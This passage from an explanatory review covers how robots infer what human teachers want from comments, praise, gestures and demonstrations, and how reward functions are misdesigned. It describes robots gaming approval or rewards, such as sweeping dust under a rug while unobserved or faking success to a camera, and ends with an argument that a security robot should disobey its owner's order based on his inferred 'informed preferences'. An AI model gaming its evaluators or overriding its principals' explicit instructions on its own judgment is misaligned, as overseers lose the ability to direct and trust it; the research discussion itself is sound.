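Here σ² represents uncertainty about the comment and falls as the model's confidence rises. Suppose the push alone would raise the weight for avoiding cones by 0.2, and the model's estimate, based on the comment, is an increase of 1. If the model's confidence is 0.9, σ² is about 0.01 and the weight rises by 0.99. If its confidence is 0.2, σ² is 16 and the weight rises by only 0.25. The weights of features unrelated to the comment hardly change, so a driver who says "steer clear of the cone" is unlikely to teach the car to leave its lane for no reason.

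In simulated driving, learning from pushes alone left an average error of 0.51 in the weights. Adding "steer clear of the cone" reduced the error to 0.17, and even "be careful" reduced it to 0.28. However, the model could interpret vague comments only when its input also included what the push had changed.

In simulation, a version that used only the model's interpretation of the comment and its context did about as well as the full method. It did significantly worse with 15 non-expert drivers, who were harder to understand. The drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any one feature on the robot's list. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", but the model interpreted it correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

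A comment can also reveal a feature missing from the robot's list, such as the wine glass that it couldn't learn about from a push. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method for this called FLEX. A language model receives a typed correction, a description of the task and the robot's current features. Given "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds distance from the laptop as a feature, extends this to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

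Twelve people typed a series of five corrections for each task. When the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each series. But the researchers had chosen what people should want: to keep coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from anything flammable and a bowling ball away from fragile objects. Most people would share these aims, so a model can guess them from common sense. The researchers acknowledge that this common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly someone feels, so it learns nothing from the words "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

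### Turning comments into plans and movements

In Chen, Jain and colleagues' *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), a language model writes the robot's plan as a computer program. It receives the task, a record of what happened when the previous program ran, and a person's comment, such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". It then rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a rule for later tasks. In a study with six people, rules saved from an earlier task reduced the average number of requests for help on a similar task from 4.67 to 0.83.

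But the saved rules were incomplete. If the robot happened to get a good grip during the first task, nobody commented on it because there was no problem to explain, so the robot had no rule to use when a similar grip failed later.

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used a comment to adjust a robot's movements directly. A language model converts a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a direction, an approximate size and a time, and the robot adds this adjustment to its usual movements. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the arm picked up and placed a familiar object in only 10 of 30 trials. With one sentence for each failing group of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30, and a second test with a familiar object gave the same result. But the robot still failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, because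 it needed a better plan and the sentence could only adjust its movements.

Both studies also examined whether a vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, could replace the person who watches the robot and writes the comments.

| Test | With a person's comments | With a model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts at eight real tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 65 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
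| Failures fixed in familiar simulated tasks (Kwon and colleagues) | 65 of 139 | 0 of 139 |
| Failures fixed in unfamiliar simulated tasks (Kwon and colleagues) | 33 of 328 | 0 of 328 |

Chen and colleagues found that people noticed things the model had trouble detecting, such as when the gripper let go of an object too far above a surface. People also knew to tell the robot to close its gripper slowly so that a baseball wouldn't slip. Kwon and colleagues think that the person mainly contributed a sense of when the robot had missed and by how far.

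The comparison favours people somewhat, because experts or the researchers wrote the comments in these tests. Kwon and colleagues also used a small model, GPT-5 mini, with simple instructions. A stronger model might do better, although they cite tests in which the much newer GPT-6 Astra still made mistakes in height, angle and timing when it controlled a robot directly.

### Do language models already know what people mean?

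Language models make a robot much better at guessing what a typical person would mean by a comment than the word lists of 2020 did, because they have learned social conventions from billions of sentences. They can often recognise a polite complaint, and they can draw on everyday facts, such as that coffee damages laptops.

A particular teacher may not want what most people want. Suppose the robot is about to put a chipped mug in the cupboard and the teacher says "not that one". A language model might estimate that 80 per cent of people would want to throw the mug away and 20 per cent would want to keep it for another use, such as holding paintbrushes. Both groups are equally likely to make the comment, so it doesn't change the estimate. Even if the estimate is accurate, a robot that acts on it will throw the mug away against the wishes of one teacher in five.

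The robot also needs to know what the teacher could see. The earlier calculation for "some of those are right" assumed that the teacher could see all four mugs. If the robot's body was hiding one, the teacher couldn't have said "all" with confidence, so the probability that all four are right should stay close to 25 per cent instead of falling to 6. Viewpoint also matters for simple descriptions. When Kwon and colleagues asked a robot for "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of its camera image, not the one in the middle of the row on the table. Misreading positions in this way accounted for about half of the instructions that the two robot policies they tested failed to follow.

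Comparisons can also be ambiguous. "That's better" might mean that the mug is now in the right place, or only that the shelf is a better place for it than the sink. A record of the robot's earlier attempts would help the model identify what the teacher might be comparing, but the teacher may be thinking of yesterday's attempt or of how someone else does the task.

Background information can mislead a model. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), researchers told a vision-language model that the robot's role was to assist people. The model then interpreted an image of someone who didn't need help as showing someone who did. Similarly, a household robot told it is a tidying assistant could take "not that one", said about a mug, as a request to clear the mug away. It could avoid this by asking the teacher whether to keep the mug.

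## Can a robot learn to read its teacher while it learns the task?

A language model can estimate what most people mean by "not that one", but a household robot works for one person. A robot that knew the task could learn that person's habits by putting mugs in right and wrong places and recording the reactions, and one that knew the habits could learn the task from the reactions. At first the robot knows neither, so it has to work out both from the same evidence.

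### Two unknowns at once

Cederborg and Oudeyer describe the problem using two unknown functions. The utility function, u, measures how much the teacher wants each action in each situation. The signal transform, Ω, takes u, the current situation and everything that has happened so far, and gives the probability of each signal the teacher might produce. One possible Ω describes a teacher who demonstrates the right action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. Another describes a teacher who scores each action by its utility minus the average utility of the robot's last six actions.

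If the robot knew Ω, it could update its belief in each possible u after every signal. When it doesn't know Ω, it has to update its belief in every pair of u and Ω:

P(u, Ω | signal) = P(u, Ω) × P(signal | situation, history, u, Ω) / Z

Z is the sum of the products for all the pairs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that include it. I-SABL, the program that learned what a dog trainer's silence meant, solves a small version of this problem. Ω can describe any habit and any signal, including a glance or a demonstration.

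### Silence about one box, praise about another

Suppose the robot is packing mugs, and the teacher wants them all in box A or all in box B. The teacher either only praises or only criticises, and misjudges 10 per cent of placements. The robot considers the four combinations of box and feedback style equally likely.

The robot puts a mug in box A, and the teacher says nothing. A teacher who wants A and only criticises would stay silent 90 per cent of the time, as would one who wants B and only praises, because the first usually has nothing to criticise and the second has nothing to praise. The other two teachers would stay silent only if they misjudged the placement. The robot then puts a mug in box B, and the teacher praises it.

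| Goal and teacher | At the start | After silence about A | After praise about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, only praises | 25% | 5% | 1.2% |
| A, only criticises | 25% | 45% | 0% |
| B, only praises | 25% | 45% | 98.8% |
| B, only criticises | 25% | 5% | 0% |

After the silence, each goal still has a probability of 50 per cent. The praise rules out both pairs in which the teacher only criticises. The products for the remaining pairs are 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for A and 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 for B, so the probability of B rises to 0.405 / 0.41, or about 99 per cent. The robot can now also interpret the earlier silence as a sign that box A was wrong, because this teacher praises correct placements.

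Without the earlier silence, the praise would have raised the probability of B to only 90 per cent. The silence helped by linking the goal to the kind of teacher. If the goal was A, the teacher probably gave only criticism, and if the goal was B, only praise. The silence did not change the probability of either goal or either kind of teacher, so a robot that stored one set of probabilities for goals and a separate set for teachers would lose this link and reach only 90 per cent.

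Keeping track of every pair soon becomes impractical. A thousand possible goals and a thousand possible teachers make a million pairs, and real preferences and habits can vary continuously. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest keeping a limited number of promising hypotheses, discarding those that predict the teacher's signals badly and creating new ones. Like I-SABL, the robot can also alternate between improving its model of the teacher and its guess about the task. This resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other.

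Alternating between guessing the task and guessing how the teacher gives feedback can make a robot overconfident. Suppose the teacher says nothing about box A, and the robot happens to guess that A is the goal. It concludes that the teacher only criticises, so it takes the silence as approval of A. If it had started by guessing B, it would have become just as convinced of B. Keeping several hypotheses with different starting guesses reduces this risk. Cederborg and Oudeyer sketched these algorithms but didn't test them.

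### Several reasons to press one button

Real teachers follow different rules at different times. The same person may press the plus button because the robot did well, because it did better than before, or because it has failed repeatedly and looks sad. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore suggest modelling a teacher as a collection of signal generators. Each generator is a rule for producing signals and is more active in some situations than in others. One might make the teacher repeat a demonstration after the robot copies it badly, while another might make the teacher look at an object the robot has just mishandled.

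The robot has to estimate what signals each generator produces, when each generator is active, which one produced each past signal, and what the teacher wants. A better estimate of any of these helps the robot estimate the others.

The source of a signal matters because a teacher may press plus to encourage the robot rather than to judge its attempt. Suppose the robot has failed three times to stack two mugs, and the teacher presses plus after its fourth attempt. The robot can't see whether this attempt succeeded and initially gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. A teacher who is judging the attempt would press plus after 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures. If the robot assumes that the teacher is judging, it raises its estimate to 90 per cent.

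But suppose that, after three failures, this teacher is equally likely to be judging or encouraging, and always presses plus when encouraging. The probability of a plus is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 after a success and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 after a failure. A plus therefore raises the chance of success only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55), or about 63 per cent, and the chance that the press was encouragement is 67 per cent.

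Other signals can help the robot tell encouragement from success. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that a triumphant smile and a cry of "Great!" just after the teacher sees the result could rule out encouragement. In the example, this would raise the chance of success back to at least 90 per cent. Even a robot that simply ignored presses that were probably encouragement would do better than one that took every press as a sign of success.

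### Using one signal to decode another

The robot can look back at a task it has mastered to learn when its teacher tends to encourage it. Suppose it learned where mugs go, mainly from demonstrations. It now knows which of its early attempts failed, so it can check how the teacher reacted to them. If the teacher often pressed plus after a failure while speaking in a particular tone, that tone may be a sign of encouragement. The robot can test this idea on a second task before relying on it in a third.

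The same method can reveal when a teacher's judgement is unreliable. In an example from Cederborg and Oudeyer, 90 per cent of a teacher's evaluations are correct, and the other 10 per cent are wrong because something blocks the teacher's view. With enough evaluations, the robot can learn the task despite the errors, then identify the wrong evaluations and look for what they have in common. Once it discovers that the teacher's view was blocked, it can give less weight to evaluations made under that condition in every later task.

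Cederborg and Oudeyer compare this to building a model of an unseen object from descriptions in several languages, none of which the reader fully understands. With enough descriptions from different points of view, the reader can learn something about the object. This helps them understand each language better, and so learn more about the object.

The method can also spread a mistake. If the robot learned the wrong place for mugs, it will treat its correct placements as failures and may conclude that a smile means disapproval. It could then misinterpret smiles about plates too. The robot may notice the error if it tests a new interpretation on a task it learned in some other way.

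### Signals with no agreed meaning

A teacher might also use gestures or sounds that nobody has explained to the robot. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a system that started with some signs it understood and learned the meaning of new ones along with the task. The teacher could use phrases such as "go left" or "bad robot". The system also had to work out what kind of feedback the teacher was giving, and in simulation it could learn even when the feedback was noisy.

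A robot may be able to learn a task even if it understands none of the teacher's signals, because some combinations of task and meaning fit what it has done and heard better than others. Suppose a teacher says "ba" and "ti" for "right" and "wrong", but the robot doesn't know which is which. A mug belongs in the cupboard, on the shelf or in the drawer. The robot tries each place once and hears "ba" for the cupboard and "ti" for the other two.

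If the mug belongs in the cupboard, the teacher's words are consistent, with "ba" meaning "right" and "ti" meaning "wrong". If it belongs on the shelf, "ti" should mean "right", but then the teacher should have said "ba" about the drawer. If it belongs in the drawer, the same conflict arises with the shelf. With a 10 per cent error rate, and all places and meanings equally likely at the start, the probability that the mug belongs in the cupboard rises from 33 to about 80 per cent.

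This wouldn't work if there were only two places. If the teacher said "ba" about the cupboard and "ti" about the shelf, it could be that the cupboard is right and "ba" means "right", or that the shelf is right and "ti" means "right". Both explanations would fit equally well, however many attempts the robot made.

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues developed an algorithm that solves a task while assigning meanings to the person's signals. They tested it on simulated signals and on real recordings of brain activity. Interpreting such recordings normally requires a calibration session, in which the person produces signals whose meaning the machine already knows. To plan efficiently, the algorithm had to account for its uncertainty about both the task and the signals. For example, a robot that knows only what the task is, or only what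 the signals mean, should choose actions that reveal the other.

The algorithm assumes that the teacher and the robot share expectations about which tasks and meanings are possible. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, a thesis on the same problem, similarly gives the robot a limited set of possible tasks. If the teacher wants something that isn't on the list, the robot may settle on the listed task that best fits the signals.

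Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, instead gave their robot a reliable way to judge its own actions. This was a reward function, praise and criticism whose meaning the robot already knew, or both. The teacher could also make gestures, such as pointing left. The robot knew that a gesture was an instruction but not which action it referred to.

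Whenever the robot acted after a gesture, it noted whether the result was better or worse than it had predicted. If turning left worked well in several places where the teacher had made the same gesture, the gesture probably meant "turn left". The robot could then follow the gesture in places where it hadn't yet learned what to do. In simulated sorting and maze tasks, and on a real robot, the method sped up learning and required fewer signals from the teacher. The method is less useful for a robot that has no reward function and is uncertain what the teacher's praise means.

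### Treating every signal as a choice

Cederborg and Oudeyer allow Ω to take almost any form, so a designer still has to decide which forms to consider. Jeon and colleagues offer a single rule for many kinds of signal, which they call reward-rational choice. As in their off-switch example, the robot lists what the person could have done and works out what robot behaviour each option stands for. It then assumes that the person chose according to

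P(option c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β is the rationality parameter. This formula can be derived by assuming only that the person comes within a certain distance of the best reward on average.

Suppose a teacher chooses between the cupboard and the shelf and values their preferred place 1 point more than the other. The robot initially considers the two preferences equally likely. The table shows the effect of β.

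| β | Chance that the teacher chooses the place they prefer | Robot's confidence after one choice | Robot's confidence after three identical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 99.99% |

When β is 0, the teacher chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. As β grows very large, each choice becomes proof that the chosen option is at least as good as the others. If the robot sets β too high, it will give the teacher's mistakes too much weight. Suppose β is really 0.5 but the robot assumes it is 3. The teacher's first choice has a 38 per cent chance of being the place they like less, and if it is, the robot will be 95 per cent confident in the wrong answer.

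β and the rewards only appear multiplied together, which makes them hard to separate. A teacher with a β of 1 and a 3-point preference behaves exactly like one with a β of 3 and a 1-point preference. This doesn't matter if the robot only needs to know which place is better. It matters more if the robot has to decide whether a mild preference for the cupboard is worth a long detour.

The formula can also describe praise that depends on the teacher's expectations. Jeon and colleagues let praise stand for what the robot did and criticism for what the teacher expected it to do. If β is 1 and the robot's action is worth 6, a teacher who expected an action worth 4 will praise it 88 per cent of the time, while one who expected an action worth 8 will praise it 12 per cent of the time. The robot therefore has to estimate both what the teacher wants and what they expected.

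The robot combines several signals by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal so that a clumsy push can count for less than a clear instruction. Multiplying assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, which isn't true if the teacher's bad mood affects them all.

Reward-rational choice is easier to use than a completely open Ω, but the robot can misread feedback if it is wrong about which options the teacher had. Suppose the teacher says "no" while carrying a tray. If the robot assumes the teacher could also have moved its arm, it may infer from the choice to speak that the mistake was minor, when the teacher had no free hand. Encouragement also doesn't fit the rule for praise and criticism, because a teacher who encourages a sad robot isn't comparing its action with what they expected. A designer could use reward-rational choice for most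 signals and add a separate generator for encouragement.

### Choosing an action as a test

The robot can also act to find out what its teacher means. Cederborg and Oudeyer give the example of repeating an action to learn whether a teacher rewards quality or progress. Only a teacher who rewards quality should praise the same action twice. If both kinds of teacher make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, and the robot initially considers them equally likely, a teacher's silence after one repetition raises the probability that the teacher rewards progress from 50 to 90 per cent.

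Repeating an action isn't always a good test. In the two-box example, suppose the teacher stayed silent when the robot put a mug in box A, and the robot puts another mug there. If the teacher praises it, the robot learns that this teacher gives praise, so the new praise favours A but the earlier silence now favours B, and the two cancel out exactly. Criticism or more silence would also leave each goal at 50 per cent. Trying box B is a much better test, because there is an 82 per cent chance that the teacher will praise or criticise the placement, and either reaction would make the robot about 99 per cent sure of the goal.

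Jeon and colleagues use the same principle to let a robot choose what kind of feedback to ask for. The robot calculates how much it is likely to learn about the reward from each kind, and can also consider how much of the person's time each would take. In their tests, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little. Later, it did better by showing the person two possible movements and asking which they preferred.

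A test is useful only if its result could change what the robot does. Two very different theories about the teacher may lead the robot to put every mug in the same place, and then the robot has no reason to bother the teacher to find out which is right. Cederborg and Oudeyer also warn against simply looking for surprises, because a robot that did so might spend all day watching television static, which is always unpredictable but contains no information about what the teacher wants.

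The robot may also need to time its actions so that it can learn from the teacher's reaction. Suppose it doesn't know whether its teacher wants a clean floor or just one that looks clean. If it sweeps dust under the rug while the teacher is out, it will probably get the same approval whichever they want. If the teacher is watching, their reaction may show which it is. A robot that maximised approval would instead wait until the teacher had left.

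Asking again doesn't help if the teacher's answers are inherently variable. *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023) presents a method that separately estimates what the robot hasn't learned yet and how ambiguous the demonstrations are. A robot that has never seen a gravy boat will learn a lot from a demonstration, but it may learn very little from one more demonstration if the teacher sometimes puts bowls on the shelf and sometimes in the cupboard. The robot used these estimates to ask for help when it seemed most necessary. It learned better than robots using other methods when the teachers were highly ambiguous, and a user study found that the method also improved the teaching experience.

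Teachers can help the robot by choosing clearer examples. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) describes a table with a green block next to a red one and a blue block further away. The teacher wants the blue block to be near the green one. If they move the blue block across, it also ends up near the red block, so the learner can't tell which of the two the teacher meant. If they move the green block to the blue one instead, the red block stays where it was and the goal is clear.

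One study trained a simulated teacher to prefer demonstrations from which it could infer its own goal. The study also trained a learner to move in ways that made its goals easy to infer, because the learner used its own policy to interpret the teacher's demonstrations. The pair learned faster and with less ambiguity than a teacher and learner without this training, especially when there were few demonstrations. But both were computer programs with the same possible goals and actions, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right. A person may not know which demonstration would be clearest to a robot.

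### When the teacher is adapting too

Teachers change their behaviour in response to the robot, including its tests, but so far the robot has treated Ω as a fixed habit that it can gradually discover. If the robot deliberately puts a mug in a place it suspects is wrong, its teacher may think it has forgotten the last lesson and repeat a demonstration, start encouraging it or give up. Cederborg and Oudeyer allow for this by making Ω depend on the whole history, and note that a teacher may lose interest if the robot keeps repeating itself.

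The 2026 review by Dallas and colleagues gives further evidence of this. In one study it discusses, people gave demonstrations to a robot that would learn from them only after the session. When the robot changed its position between demonstrations, people thought it more important to give varied examples than when it stayed still. The robot that moved also performed better afterwards.

In another study in the review, people gave repetitive demonstrations when they couldn't see what the robot had learned. Other versions of the robot learned during the session and asked for particular demonstrations, which reduced repetition and the mental effort of teaching. But Dallas and colleagues also note that while showing each stage of the robot's learning can help teachers understand what it has learned, it may give them more work than hiding those stages would, such as answering questions or labelling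 examples.

These findings come from a small, varied selection of studies, so they don't show how large the effects would be at home. They do suggest that Ω should include what the teacher thinks the robot knows. Suppose the robot has learned that plates go in the rack but hasn't had a chance to show it. The teacher may repeat the instruction because they don't know the robot has learned it, and the robot shouldn't take the repetition as a sign that it was wrong. Putting one plate in the rack while the teacher watches could correct their impression and make their next signal easier to interpret.

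### Pairs that no signal can separate

Even the best test can't always reveal what a teacher wants. In the two-box example, the robot assumed that praise usually follows a correct placement. Suppose it also considers that the teacher might be contrary, praising wrong placements and criticising correct ones. A contrary teacher who wants B will praise mugs in A and criticise mugs in B, just like an ordinary teacher who wants A. If the two teachers also make mistakes equally often, the robot can't tell them apart, whatever sequence of placements it tries. If it starts with a 1 per cent probability that its teacher is contrary and considers both goals equally likely, it can never be more than 99 per cent sure of the goal.

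Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns what the person wants into what they do. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The table gives four explanations that fit a person's behaviour equally well.

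| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| Roughly what an observer would suppose | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human biases |
| The exact opposite | By reliably working against their own wishes |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits that have nothing to do with any wish |
| To do exactly what they are doing | Perfectly |

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what they would do in every situation. Asking them doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because their answers are also behaviour that each explanation can account for.

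Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably lead to the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the explanation with opposite wishes is about as simple as the ordinary one. The last two explanations in the table are close to the simplest possible. The ordinary one is probably more complex because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The researchers argue that the ordinary explanation is more complex than those two but don't prove it, and their results on simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language.

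People infer each other's wishes every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. A robot can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, so a designer has to build some of them in.

The methods described earlier rely on such assumptions too. Jeon and colleagues assume that people tend to choose better options, so β can't be negative. Without this limit, reversing the signs of β and every reward would produce the same choices. In the example with "ba" and "ti", the robot assumed only one place was right. If "anywhere except the cupboard" were also a possible goal, "ti" could mean "right", and this explanation would fit the record just as well.

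These assumptions seem reasonable for most teachers. Few people consistently praise what they dislike, and a robot that took this possibility very seriously would be useless. Feedback with two ordinary explanations is a bigger practical problem. A teacher who praises everything may like all of the robot's choices or may be trying to encourage it, and a different test might get the same reaction.

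When two explanations predict the same signals, Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest that the robot weigh them by how likely they were at the start and choose the action with the best average result. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the teacher values the cupboard at 10 and the shelf at 6, and a 30 per cent chance that the teacher values the cupboard at 0 and the shelf at 10. The cupboard's average value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the shelf's is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2, so the robot should use the shelf, although its teacher probably prefers the cupboard.

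## Can success be defined before the robot meets its teacher?

A designer could avoid much of this guesswork by deciding what counts as success before the robot leaves the factory. The robot would then have a reward function to maximise and need its teacher's reactions only as hints about how to collect more reward. This works for some tasks but often fails in a home, because the designer has to write the reward function in terms the robot can sense. The teacher may care about something the robot can't sense, something nobody foresaw, or something that only this teacher wants.

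### What the designer has to write down

The kitchen reward function gave 10 points for a mug in the cupboard. To use it, the robot needs a program that recognises a mug in a cupboard from camera images, which is feasible. But suppose the teacher also cares whether the clatter wakes a baby in the next room. If the robot has no way of knowing about the baby, the designer can't include the baby's sleep in the reward function. The robot gives no weight to anything the function leaves out, so it will make any amount of noise to put the mug away a second sooner.

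Designers also can't foresee every situation. Cederborg describes a robot that runs errands in a city and has a rule to keep out of the way of cars. If every car it saw in training had a combustion engine, its concept of a car may include the engine, and it may not give way to an electric car, whereas a person would extend the rule.

Even a familiar task can involve many concerns. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest that a self-driving car's reward function should cover progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer must then combine these into one number. The right balance may differ between regions and between the people affected, so a manufacturer might need many reward functions.

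### How often designers get it wrong

Knox and colleagues examined 19 published papers in which programs learned to drive. For nine of the papers, they could work out how the reward function would score a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and how it would score a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher score.

The researchers also calculated how much risk each function would accept. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as a parked car, so this function favours driving whenever crashes are rarer than that. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000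 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A designer might defend a small crash penalty because a large one could teach a beginner program never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane. Designers add such hints because a program can take a very long time to learn from a reward that comes only at the end. But the hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

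Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested whether experts could write a reward function for a much simpler task. A program moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst. A correct reward would have been one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise, and all the available learning algorithms could have learned from it.

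Almost everyone (97 per cent) added hints anyway, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function that didn't capture the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the functions led to the intended behaviour, but only 47 per cent did so when they were in opposite corners. One participant chose these rewards:

| State of the program | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
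| Hungry but not thirsty | +0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | +1 |

The participant had ranked the four states from best to worst without considering how the rewards would add up. The program can earn 0.3 on almost every step by standing at the water and drinking. If it goes to look for food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose a point for every step back to the water while hungry. Its best policy is to keep drinking and never eat. In the study, 83 per cent of participants ranked states in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned the total reward. The people who praised virtual dogs for walking in circles had made much the same mistake, but the participants in this study knew how the algorithms worked.

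Many participants also tuned their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a version that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A designer who changes a robot's learning algorithm therefore can't assume that the old reward function will still work.

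The study covered one small task, and most participants were students with only an hour to work on it. A professional team would have more time, but a household task would be far more complicated and would have no agreed measure of success to check the reward function against. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for checking driving reward functions, apart from a list of eight manual checks that is hard to apply to complex traffic.

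A robot can allow for some of these errors by treating the written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), proposed inferring the true objective from the written function and the setting the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests the kitchen robot only with sturdy mugs. The function's value for a crystal glass never affects the tests, so it is weak evidence of how the designer would want the robot to treat one. The robot should be careful with the glass until it knows more. This method helps with unforeseen situations, but it infers the designer's wishes, which may not be the teacher's.

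### When a fixed measure is enough

People can also define success with examples instead of a written rule. They label finished attempts as successes or failures, and a program learns from camera images to tell the two apart. The robot then receives a reward whenever this success detector recognises a success. Q-OIL's pen-and-bowl test used such a detector.

A detector suits a task like this because a single image shows the result and almost everyone would agree on it. A kitchen robot's task is similar once its teacher has made clear that mugs go in the cupboard. With a detector for mugs in cupboards, the robot could practise unsupervised for hours. Trying to infer the teacher's hidden wishes at that stage would mostly create more opportunities for mistakes.

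But a success detector is still a reward function, and it covers only what its images and labels contain. If the labels depend on the final image, a robot can chip the mug on the way and still count as successful. It might also learn to hold the mug where it only appears to the camera to be in the cupboard. Labels collected in other people's kitchens reflect where those people want their mugs. The robot's own teacher could supply the labels but, like Kongsilp's simulated customers, they can judge only what they see.

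### Seven steps to a real teacher

Cederborg and Oudeyer examine where the idea of measurable success fails by starting with an idealised teacher and removing one simplification at a time.

| Step | The situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot and the teacher see everything. The teacher has a complete utility function, and the robot knows how the teacher's signals depend on it. |
| 2 | The robot has to learn what the signals mean. |
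| 3 | The robot can choose actions that will get it more informative signals. |
| 4 | The teacher no longer sees everything. |
| 5 | The robot no longer sees everything either. |
| 6 | The robot no longer knows how likely each kind of teacher is. |
| 7 | A real person, with no complete utility function, replaces the idealised teacher. |

In the first six steps, a robot's success is the average utility, counting all consequences, of the actions its policy chooses. The robot never sees this number and has to estimate it from the teacher's signals, using the joint inference described earlier. From the fourth step, the teacher can't calculate it reliably either, because they may not know what the robot did. At the seventh step the number is no longer defined, because Cederborg and Oudeyer don't assume that a real person has a utility function in their head covering every possible situation.

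Suppose a researcher simulates a teacher who values the cupboard at 10 and the shelf at 4, and whose frowns and remarks depend on these values. The researcher can use the values to check how well the robot is doing, but the robot receives only the frowns and remarks. If a real person then takes over and reacts in the same way, the robot makes the same choices, but the researcher no longer has any values to check them against.

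Researchers could report success rates in most of the experiments described so far because they had decided what people should want, such as a cake or a dog that walks to its house. The results show how well a robot can learn an assigned goal, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would serve someone who has never worked out exactly what they want.

### What an informed teacher would want

Cederborg and Oudeyer have no number to use as a measure of success, so they define it by the teacher's informed preferences. An informed version of the teacher would know facts, unfamiliar concepts and options that the actual teacher hadn't thought of. The robot's best action is whatever this informed version would think best for the actual teacher, who still lacks that knowledge.

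The teacher's own values determine what is relevant. Suppose a teacher is delighted with a clean flat but doesn't know that the noise of the cleaning disturbed the neighbours. The noise counts against the robot's method if the teacher would mind once they found out, but not otherwise.

Cederborg and Oudeyer apply the definition to an example in which Steve has bought an expensive security robot to get revenge on Bill. Steve expects Bill to break into his building and wants a video to show the police. One night, a masked stranger much taller than Bill drives a truck through the door and starts loading the truck. The robot hides, sets off the alarm and sends Steve video. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, punishes it heavily when he sees that it is hiding, and then orders it forward. If it obeys, the burglar will see it and steal it.

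A robot that follows orders or maximises approval would move forward. But Steve gave both the order and the punishment because he thought the burglar was Bill. If he knew that a stranger was about to take his robot, he would probably want it to stay hidden. That would be his informed preference, even though he ordered the opposite.

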